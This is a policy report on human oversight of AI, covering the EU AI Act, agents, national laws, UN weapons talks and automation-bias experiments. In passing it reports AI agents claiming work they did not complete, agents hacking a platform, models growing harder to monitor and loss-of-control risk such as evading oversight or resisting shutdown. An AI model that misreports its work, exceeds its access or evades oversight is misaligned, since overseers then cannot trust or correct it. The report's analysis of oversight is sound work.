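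Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss. In Bauer's model, US and Austrian law allow little beyond compensation, while English law allows more if the payment protects a legitimate interest. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised human backup as such an interest. Even if the agency pays, the money goes to the bank, not the applicant.

### Failure one: a hidden defect

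Suppose the ranking tool gives almost every foreign degree a low score. The seller's tests revealed the problem, but the instructions don't mention it. A well-trained recruiter who reads the files carefully sees only "qualification match: low".

Once the duties apply, the seller is answerable under Article 16 because it sold a tool that does not meet the Act's requirements on information and oversight. When the seller has reason to think that the tool does not comply, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool and inform the bank. The recruiter could not have discovered the defect from a single file and should not be blamed.

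The seller may have built the tool on another company's model and know little about the cause of the defect. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on recruitment systems of this kind. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they conclude that the seller remains responsible for the final system but may lack the technical information to show that it complies. The missing information also makes oversight harder for the employer. Article 25(4) requires the seller and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs.

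The bank may have complied with Article 26 at first. But if it sees that foreign graduates have stopped getting interviews, it has reason to suspect the tool and must suspend it. If it keeps using the tool, the bank is itself in breach. The bank also made the hiring decisions, so it is the natural defendant in a discrimination claim, whatever the seller concealed. It is much less clear whether the applicant could sue the seller. Product liability does not cover the loss, and a national court would have to accept that a software company owes a duty of care to people with whom it has no contract.

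### Failure two: an understaffed review

Here the tool works as described, and its instructions recommend ten minutes per file. The bank gives one recruiter an hour for 200 rejections.

The bank is answerable because it ignored the instructions and denied the recruiter the support that Article 26(2) requires. It has probably also made solely automated decisions under the GDPR, so applicants could claim compensation if no exception applies and they can prove damage. If the instructions did not mention time, the case under the AI Act would depend on what "necessary support" means.

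The seller could share responsibility if it advertised the tool as a way for one recruiter to process 200 applicants an hour. The seller must design for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a workload it had advertised. The recruiter is the clearest example of a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it, and would be wise to object to the workload in writing.

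### Failure three: a recruiter who ignores a warning

In the last case, the tool displays a warning that it has rarely processed the applicant's foreign qualification and that its score is unreliable. The recruiter has enough time, understands the warning and can override the score, but rejects the applicant without opening the file.

The recruiter is at fault and may face discipline, or a personal claim if national law allows one, but the AI Act does not penalise the recruiter. Perhaps neither company has broken the Act either, because the seller built a working warning and the bank assigned a competent person with authority and support. Article 26(2) appears to require the bank to choose and equip its overseers properly, but not to guarantee that they always act well.

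If the applicant has a discrimination claim, the bank still has to answer for the rejection. It is also responsible under the GDPR for its data processing. It is unclear how a court would divide any loss between the bank and the recruiter. In its discussion of AI agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that no court has yet apportioned responsibility between an agent's principal and the person who reviews the agent's actions.

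Responsibility should depend partly on how often the warning appeared and how often it was right. A recruiter who ignored a warning that appeared on only one file in 200 was careless. But if it appeared on 150 of the 200 and was usually wrong, the recruiter had learned from experience to dismiss it, and the seller should have tested whether anyone would still notice it. The bank must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If those logs record how often recruiters dismissed the warning, the bank could hardly claim that it had no way of knowing they did.

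## Does the duty reach general-purpose models and AI agents?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of all high-risk systems, including AI agents that qualify as high-risk and carry out many steps by themselves. It does not apply to the general-purpose models that agents run on. Companies that make the most advanced models must manage the risk that people lose control of them, but they do not have to ensure that anyone supervises a particular use.

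### What model providers owe

According to the European Parliament, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The bank's tool is high-risk because it ranks job applicants. The general-purpose model inside it would have the same legal status in a recipe app.

Article 53 generally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for the authorities. The provider must also give companies that build on the model the information they need to meet their own duties. The seller of the ranking tool might learn from that information which kinds of application the model handles badly, and warn recruiters about them. But *Regulating AI Agents* finds the required disclosures too general to support close oversight of an agent.

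Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. Such a risk comes from a model's most powerful capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and could spread through the many products built on the model.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Companies need not sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they comply. *Regulating AI Agents* counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. Signatories must examine four risks in every model of this kind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down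 the model. For loss of control, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The provider looks for sources of the risk, such as a model's ability to evade human oversight.
2. It tests the model in realistic conditions, including as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over time. Independent evaluators have a key role.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin because the tests may have missed something.
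4. If the risk is too high, it restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The Code says little about how people would control an agent. It mentions making a model's reasoning transparent but does not discuss model-level emergency stops or oversight procedures.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) requires signatories to give particular people responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. These people need enough staff, money, information and computing power. "Risk oversight" here means supervising how the company manages its risks, so nobody in this role would watch what a bank does with a ranking.

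A model provider could therefore show that its model does not resist being shut down, while a tool built on the model rejects 280 applicants whose files nobody has opened. Unfair rejections are not among the four risks that signatories must always examine. They count as a systemic risk only if they arise from the model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. That is hard to show when much weaker models can make the same mistakes.

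The model rules already apply, unlike Article 14. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and what they have changed in response. In one incident, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, Article 14 will also be harder to satisfy, because a seller can hardly explain to a recruiter what a model is doing when the model's developer cannot follow it.

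### When a general-purpose system becomes high-risk

A chatbot is a system built around a general-purpose model, so it can be high-risk even though the model alone cannot. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this can happen simply because the seller fails to rule out high-risk uses. Consider two sellers:

- One advertises its chatbot for every office task and excludes nothing. Recruitment is then part of the chatbot's intended purpose, especially if the chatbot can do it and customers will foreseeably try. The seller must design the chatbot for human oversight.
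- The other excludes every high-risk use clearly in its contracts, instructions and marketing, so its chatbot is not high-risk.

The draft arguably stretches the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its own materials, and treats foreseeable use outside that purpose as misuse. A court might hesitate to infer intent from a provider's silence. But a provider that recommends its product for every office task has arguably specified recruitment, since recruitment is an office task. Otherwise, a provider could also avoid Article 14 by keeping its description vague.

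*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, advises companies to check their advertising as well as their technical documents. Many sellers will probably respond by stating in both that their product is not for recruitment. Under Article 25, the duty to enable oversight would then move from the seller to any customer that uses the product for recruitment anyway.

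### Why agents fit Article 14 badly

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps that it selects itself, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) rest on two assumptions that often fail for agents: that an overseer can follow the system's behaviour in real time, and that it is technically possible to halt or reverse what the system does.

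Agents can act faster than people can read, several may work together, and nobody fully understands how they choose their actions. Their mistakes may also not show in any single action. When Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop in 2025, the model found suppliers and managed stock competently. But it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked, and the shop lost money. An overseer who saw only one discount might have mistaken it for good customer service.

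Reversal is difficult because some actions leave no safe state to return to. The bank can correct a score in its own files, but it cannot unsend a rejection. Automatic shutdown requires somebody to anticipate the event that should trigger it, and agents often work in situations that nobody has anticipated.

The argument is stronger about reversing actions than about halting them. A person can use a stop button without having predicted the fault, but they still have to notice it, which is a serious limitation when an agent runs while everyone is asleep.

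Article 14 requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and its oversight measures must suit the system's autonomy and context. This leaves room for new methods of oversight, but sellers must still provide some. A seller may not put a high-risk agent on the EU market if no method lets people oversee it effectively. The mismatch is therefore as much a problem for companies that want to sell such agents as for regulators.

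*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that deployers do not have to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems overstated, because the bank must follow the seller's instructions, and those instructions must describe the measures. A more realistic worry is that the instructions will be vague, since a seller has little reason to recommend constant supervision of a product that appeals to buyers mainly because it works unsupervised.

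### Setting limits beforehand

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing much of the oversight before and after the agent acts. If a person had to approve every step, there would be little point in using an agent, but periodic reviews of overall figures may come too late.

Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. But over a week, a disproportionate share of the refusals goes to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The researcher considers supervising students a central part of the job and would never have approved this pattern, but no single refusal revealed it.

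Under anticipatory oversight, the person in charge first writes what the paper calls a "normative agenda". For a recruiting agent, it might contain:

- Purposes: find candidates for five analyst posts, and put suitability ahead of speed.
- Boundaries: search only approved databases, and send no more than 60 invitations.
- Considerations: a career break is not a sign of poor performance.
- Escalation triggers: pause and call a recruiter if the agent cannot interpret a qualification, or if one group's success rate suddenly falls.

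The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects what it did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda before the next run. The researcher in the example might realize that the agenda should give students priority, which had seemed too obvious to write down.

This works only if the technology meets three conditions. The agenda must accommodate reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. People must be able to compare the agent's actions with the agenda, which they cannot do if the agent produces more justifications than they have time to read. Revisions to the agenda must reliably change the agent's behaviour before the next inspection.

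Baum and colleagues intend all this to complement intervention during the run. The escalation triggers determine when a person has to step in.

### Would that be effective oversight?

Baum and colleagues argue that their proposal is compatible with Article 14. Readable records would help an overseer understand and monitor the agent, and a clear agenda would help them interpret its output. Limits that people can change and automatic triggers would help them override or stop it. But the proposal does not match any feature to the remaining ability, which is staying aware of automation bias. This gap matters because a recruiter may trust a tidy morning summary of 300 decisions as readily as a score on a screen.

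Timing is also a problem, because Article 14(1) requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. Someone who sets an agent's limits in the evening and goes home is not overseeing it overnight in the ordinary sense. Baum and colleagues answer that setting limits and inspecting results are phases of use. Article 14(3) partly supports this, since it lets sellers build in oversight measures before the sale. So limits set beforehand can probably count towards effective oversight, but only alongside a working way to interrupt the agent.

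It is unknown whether the method reduces harm. The paper is a philosophical argument and does not test this. It acknowledges that companies could turn agendas and inspection records into "oversight theatre", and that inspection takes time and attention that employers may not provide. Its account of responsibility also assumes that one person is in charge of the agent. The paper says this account would need further work before it could cover an institution, such as a bank.

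Inspectors also need reliable records. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who tried to make working agents fail and found 11 kinds of failure. Some agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. A recruiter should therefore check the bank's own email records and not rely only on the agent's account of the night.

Baum and colleagues conclude that companies should wait to use high-risk agents if current technology cannot meet the three conditions. They leave open whether using them anyway would also breach Article 14, because that depends on each system's risks, autonomy and context.

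### Do the limits make the bank a provider?

A bank that writes its own limits changes how the agent behaves. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing an agenda could shift those duties to the deployer.

The definition of "substantial modification" in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act suggests that a bank usually would not become a provider by changing an agent's settings. A modification is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in its conformity assessment, and if it affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If the seller offers a setting for the maximum number of messages per night, a bank that enters 60 is using the product as planned. But a bank that removes a built-in pause,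 or connects the agent to tools the seller never assessed, might well become a provider.

Treating every set of limits as a modification would be perverse, because a bank could then avoid the provider's duties by setting none. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the matter. Until then, a seller can reduce the uncertainty by stating in its conformity assessment which limits customers may set.

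### One night of recruiting

Suppose the bank's head of recruitment starts an agent at 6 p.m. and goes home. The agent finds 2,000 profiles online and screens them together with 300 applications the bank has already received. It invites 30 of the applicants and 30 of the people it found online to interviews, and rejects the other 270 applicants.

This agent is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which treat an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Recruitment also includes looking for candidates before anyone has applied. For example, the draft treats a tool that searches social media, job boards and CV databases as high-risk, even though recruiters choose the criteria in advance.

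| Time | What the agent does | What a person could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | Receives its instructions | Where it may search, which criteria it may use and when it must pause |
| 7 p.m. | Searches for profiles and discards most of them | Nothing, unless a trigger pauses the run or calls someone |
| 1 a.m. | Scores the remaining profiles and the applications | Nothing at the time, but people can still change every result later |
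| 4 a.m. | Writes to applicants and candidates | Nothing if the messages go out at once, but everything if they wait |
| 8 a.m. | Reports what it has done | Whether to release the messages, reopen files or change the limits |

The most useful limit is to hold the messages until morning and send no rejection unless a recruiter releases it. This delays the process by a few hours but keeps the results reversible.

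Holding the messages does not help people whose profiles the agent discarded during the search. Suppose it drops every profile not updated for a year. This is a sensible way to avoid outdated information, but it also removes many parents on long leave. They do not appear on the morning's list, and they cannot complain because they do not know that the bank considered them. A recruiter could find the problem only by checking a sample of the discarded profiles.

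Reviewing each rejection also takes time. Reading 270 rejected applications for ten minutes each takes 45 hours, so a bank that bought the agent to save work will want to approve the rejections in bulk. Checking a sample and comparing results between groups might be enough for Article 14, which does not require a person to approve each rejection. But the unread rejections would still count as solely automated decisions under data-protection law.

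The bank could instead use its recruiters' time where mistakes do the most harm. An unsuitable invitation wastes about an hour, so the agent could send invitations overnight. Rejections could wait until someone has read the files, even if that takes the rest of the week.

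## How do laws outside the EU and the UK frame human control?

Governments outside the EU and the UK have put human control into rules in at least five ways. California exempts a business from its rules on automated decisions if a person has a real part in making those decisions. Colorado will let people ask for a human review after a decision goes against them. South Korea requires companies to supervise high-impact AI, and Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. For weapons, the US Department of Defense requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". UN negotiators have agreed on a similar phrase but not on what it requires.

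| Rules | Who bears the duty | When a person acts | What that person must be able to do | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | The business that uses the tool | Before the decision | Interpret the output, analyse it and change the decision | Not in the definition, which requires knowledge instead |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The company that uses the tool | After an adverse decision, if the person affected asks | Review the decision meaningfully and reconsider it | Implied by "meaningful" |
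| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that provide high-impact AI, or products and services using it | Article 34 sets no moment | Manage and supervise the AI | Not among the duties in Article 34 |
| Canada's directive | A senior official in the federal department | Before the decision, at the two highest impact levels | Make the final decision at those levels | Required at every level |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Those who design, authorise, direct or operate the weapon | No fixed moment | Exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Required |

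### California: when a reviewer takes the tool outside the rules

California's regulations apply when a business uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about a consumer. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers technology that uses personal information and computation to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. Software does the latter if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. The involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three conditions, which Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* paraphrases:

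- Knowledge: the reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- Review: the reviewer analyses the output and weighs it with other information.
- Authority: the reviewer can make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the bank's recruiter meets all three conditions, the ranking tool falls outside the definition, and the bank does not owe applicants the notices and other rights that depend on it. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, this creates an incentive to add a nominal human, but the three conditions limit abuse. For example, a recruiter who confirms 200 rejections in an hour does not meet them, even with full authority, because the recruiter has not analysed anything.

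California's conditions resemble the criteria in the UK regulator's draft guidance, but they are in binding regulations. They are also less demanding in one respect, since the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, whereas under the UK draft the reviewer should understand the system's limitations and risks. A recruiter who knows that a score of 70 means a good match, but not that the tool undervalues foreign degrees, might meet California's definition.

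The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. Under that draft, the bank could have owed applicants a notice even if a recruiter had read every file. The narrower final version makes sense if the recruiter's review is real, but applicants may then not learn that a ranking influenced the review.

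The agency's board approved the regulations unanimously on 24 July 2025. In *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025), Lowenstein Sandler expected them to take effect from 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

### Colorado: what remains of the right to appeal

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law gave people the right to appeal against important decisions made with high-risk AI, in areas such as employment, housing and lending. It also required companies to assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

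On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it.

Colorado's new law keeps the right to appeal but changes its form. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that someone who receives an adverse decision may ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the new law describes the review in more detail than the old one did. The review may therefore be better, but a company can now refuse it on the ground that it is not commercially reasonable.

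How much that matters will depend on how many people request a review. If 12 of the bank's rejected applicants do and each review takes ten minutes, the bank needs two hours and could hardly call this unreasonable. A retailer that receives 6,000 requests a year would need 1,000 hours and might argue that it cannot afford the staff time, so the right could be weakest against the companies that automate the most.

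In another respect, Colorado's law is broader than California's. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* quotes a definition that includes rankings and scores used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision. The duties apply when the tool materially influences the outcome, so the bank can still be covered even if its recruiter is careful. It isn't yet clear how much influence is "material". The legislature suggested that the state's Attorney General clarify this with presumptions and examples, in rules due before the law takes effect.

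Applicants cannot enforce the right themselves. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and many industries are exempt from these requirements, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a US privacy organisation. A violation can cost a company up to $20,000. But until 2030, the Attorney General must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. An applicant who believes the decision was discriminatory can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law.

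### South Korea: a duty to supervise, in a single line

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares it with the EU AI Act. Under Article 34, companies that provide high-impact AI, or products and services using it, must ensure "human management and supervision". They must also manage risks, protect users, keep records and have a plan for explaining the AI's results.

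The EU AI Act lists five abilities an overseer needs and separately tells deployers what kind of person to choose. Article 34 does neither. A company could say that a person supervises its AI if it asks an employee to look at some weekly statistics, and the article's wording alone would not prove it wrong. The details depend on lower-level rules and on guidance, which a government agency published on the day the Act took effect.

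Article 34 may also miss some users. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications probably owes the duty, because it uses the AI to provide a service to its customers. If the bank uses a high-impact tool to rank job applicants, it less clearly provides them with a service. The seller clearly owes the duty because it provides the tool, but the bank may not. The EU Act avoids this problem because its duties cover every deployer.

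The Asia Business Daily reported that a draft decree of November 2025 would require companies to publish their main measures, including those on supervision, except for trade secrets. Outsiders could then compare what a company promised with what its staff did. A company unsure whether its AI is high-impact could ask the government, which would answer within 30 days.

Some critics thought the draft too weak, and others thought it too strict. *S. Korea* cites Lee (2025), whose headline contrasted "effectively unregulated" with "detrimental to competitiveness". A one-line duty can justify both complaints, because a lax company can satisfy it with little effort, while a cautious one cannot tell how much supervision is enough.

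### Canada: more human involvement for higher stakes

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, not private companies. It applies even when an official makes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by adding an official who signs whatever the software recommends.

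Before using a system, a department completes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The score places the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Under the 2023 version of the directive, software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels. At the two higher levels, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision.

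This is close to what the European court rulings suggest, since the case for mandatory review was strongest where the consequences were serious. But the required level of human involvement depends on a questionnaire score, and the instructions have told officials to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. For a question about risk, this could make a poorly understood system look safer and so require less human involvement.

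Employee training is compulsory at every level. So even if software may decide alone, the staff who work with it must receive training.

The directive also makes an individual official responsible. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows that the duties fall on the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme or another senior official whom the head of the department names. Unlike a junior official, someone at that level can hire more reviewers or stop using the system. This makes it harder to shift the blame onto the person who handled the file.

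The same document set out amendments in November 2024, including a requirement to approve the impact assessment as well as complete and publish it. The directive is an internal government instrument, so it can be updated easily, without an act of parliament. But such a directive would not satisfy the Slovak Constitutional Court, which held that automated assessment by the state needs a basis in legislation.

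### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The EU AI Act does not cover weapons because it excludes purely military systems. The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

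Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, this duty concerns design, but the directive also places duties on people. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The department must also establish training and doctrine for each system. The general standard does not require a person to approve each attack.

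The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 paper in which the US government explained that no single level of judgment suits every situation. A ship's missile defence may leave its crew no time to assess each incoming missile, while a drone searching a town for one vehicle may give its operator several minutes. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Defense Department missed a chance to clarify wording it had used since 2012. The flexibility is justified, but it makes the standard hard to enforce. Unless someone specifies the appropriate level for a particular weapon and mission, an investigator cannot easily show that a commander fell below it.

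The standard may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update of the directive within 90 days, according to a Washington Post account relayed by Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. By late September the government had not published the update. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

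### What the UN talks agreed on

The UN talks take place under the weapons treaty whose members campaigners lobbied for meaningful human control in 2013. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The draft before its last session recognised a need for human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the measures that gave this content:

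- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess legal and ethical compliance
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of engagements
- assurance that only a person can change the target or the mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate the weapon.

In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new version, "human" describes only the judgment, so an automatic limit in the software might count as the control. Israel supported the change because the old order could suggest continuous human control of the weapon. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one on the understanding that people would still exercise the control. The UK argued that human mechanisms are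 only one part of the control that the law requires.

Singapore objected to another proposal, that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. This is a good argument against continuous control, but not against the four measures on Human Rights Watch's list. A person can still choose the area and the type of target beforehand, and switch the system off afterwards.

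The delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered all of them necessary and warned against presenting them as optional. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations and thought states should adapt them to the circumstances.

On the last day, US and Russian diplomats got several safeguards deleted in a closed meeting, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Tan. These included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, keeping a requirement of "control and human judgment".

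### Why the phrase is easier than its content

The group could adopt only what no state opposed. Under this rule, wording that each government can interpret for itself is easier to adopt than wording that would require it to change a weapon.

Several governments explained how they interpreted the phrase. In the United Nations' transcript of the closing debate, Turkey's delegate accepted it on the understanding that it created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, a week later, Russia's delegate called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted states to decide on its forms and methods. A government that reads the phrase this way takes on no new obligation by accepting it.

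The phrase also leaves open what people must control. The ICRC told the meeting that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A government could meet that standard by choosing a narrow target area in advance, and still fail the stricter standard of a campaigner who wants an operator to supervise the weapon until it strikes. Even Australia's coalition partners use three different wordings in their policies, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

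A vague agreement still has some value. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the weakened report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Austria's delegate was disappointed by the deletions but made the same case, adding that further discussion without a negotiating mandate would not resolve the remaining disputes.

At a review conference in November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, which may or may not be binding. The consensus rule lets any state block a definition of human control. A clear majority had at first supported talks on a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By the last morning, "elaborate" had replaced it, and a reference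 to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the result to US and Russian opposition.

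## Do human overseers catch the errors of AI systems?

People catch some of an AI system's errors, but not reliably. In experiments, overseers have followed discriminatory hiring advice, and doctors have accepted an AI's wrong readings of scans that they read correctly on their own. But people working with AI sometimes make fewer mistakes than either would alone. The results depend heavily on what the overseers know, how attentive they are and what they are trying to achieve.

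### Professionals with fair and biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested oversight on 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment with three stages:

1. More than 500 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it.
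2. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI used neither characteristic.
3. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from the fair AI, advice from the generic AI or no advice. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

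The researchers warned the professionals who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, a clearer warning than most bank recruiters would get.

These professionals followed the fair AI about as often as the generic one, and neither very often. A good overseer would have followed the fair one more. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

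That small influence still changed the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. This gap disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that human and algorithmic biases can combine instead of cancelling each other out. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is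 not enough to prevent discrimination.

The experiment supports that lesson, but it has limits. Nobody received the generic AI without the warning, so we cannot tell whether the warning helped. Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job, and the payments rewarded picking strong performers rather than treating people fairly. Those incentives may still resemble the ones at work. The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, and found that these professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override an AI.

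### Biased advice on job applications

In an experiment at the University of Washington, people followed biased advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people in the United States through an online platform and had usable data from 528. Most were not professional recruiters. In each task they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Four of the CVs were about equally good, two from white men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose him.

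Every participant therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated results for well-paid jobs.

| What the AI recommended | Chance that a participant chose two white candidates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
| White candidates more often | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Non-white candidates more often | 25% |
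| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They resisted a little when it recommended candidates from only one group. Even people who considered the AI's advice poor were much less likely to choose two white candidates for a well-paid job when it recommended only candidates who were not white.

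The researchers had not told participants that the AI was biased. Because the CVs were about equally good, following the AI's advice did not look like a mistake in any single task. The unfairness became clear only across hundreds of choices, and each participant made just four. A recruiter at the bank who reads one file at a time could miss a biased ranking for the same reason.

Several differences could explain why these participants followed the AI so much more often than the European professionals did, but neither experiment shows which ones mattered. The Europeans worked in the field, knew about the generic AI's bias and had to state their own preferences before seeing any advice. They also compared applicants who differed in education, income and other respects, which gave them more reasons to disagree with the AI.

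### Doctors reading scans

Medical experiments can test oversight more directly, because researchers can usually establish the right answer. Bauer cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptured knee ligaments on MRI scans. Each clinician read the same 200 scans with and without AI, two weeks apart, and half of them used the AI first.

The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI to automation bias, meaning that the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. Bauer treats this result as a failure of the requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias.

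But Bauer does not mention that the clinicians' overall accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 readings, errors fell from about 1,000 to 290, of which 132 fitted the definition of automation bias. The AI corrected 833 mistakes. Automation bias made up such a large share of the remaining errors partly because so few remained.

The study's figures imply that the AI misread about 18 of the 200 scans. On those scans, the clinicians were right about 77% of the time without AI and 67% of the time with it. They therefore caught most of the AI's errors, but fewer than they would have without seeing its answer. Across all 200 scans, clinicians using the AI still did better than the AI alone, which was right about 91% of the time.

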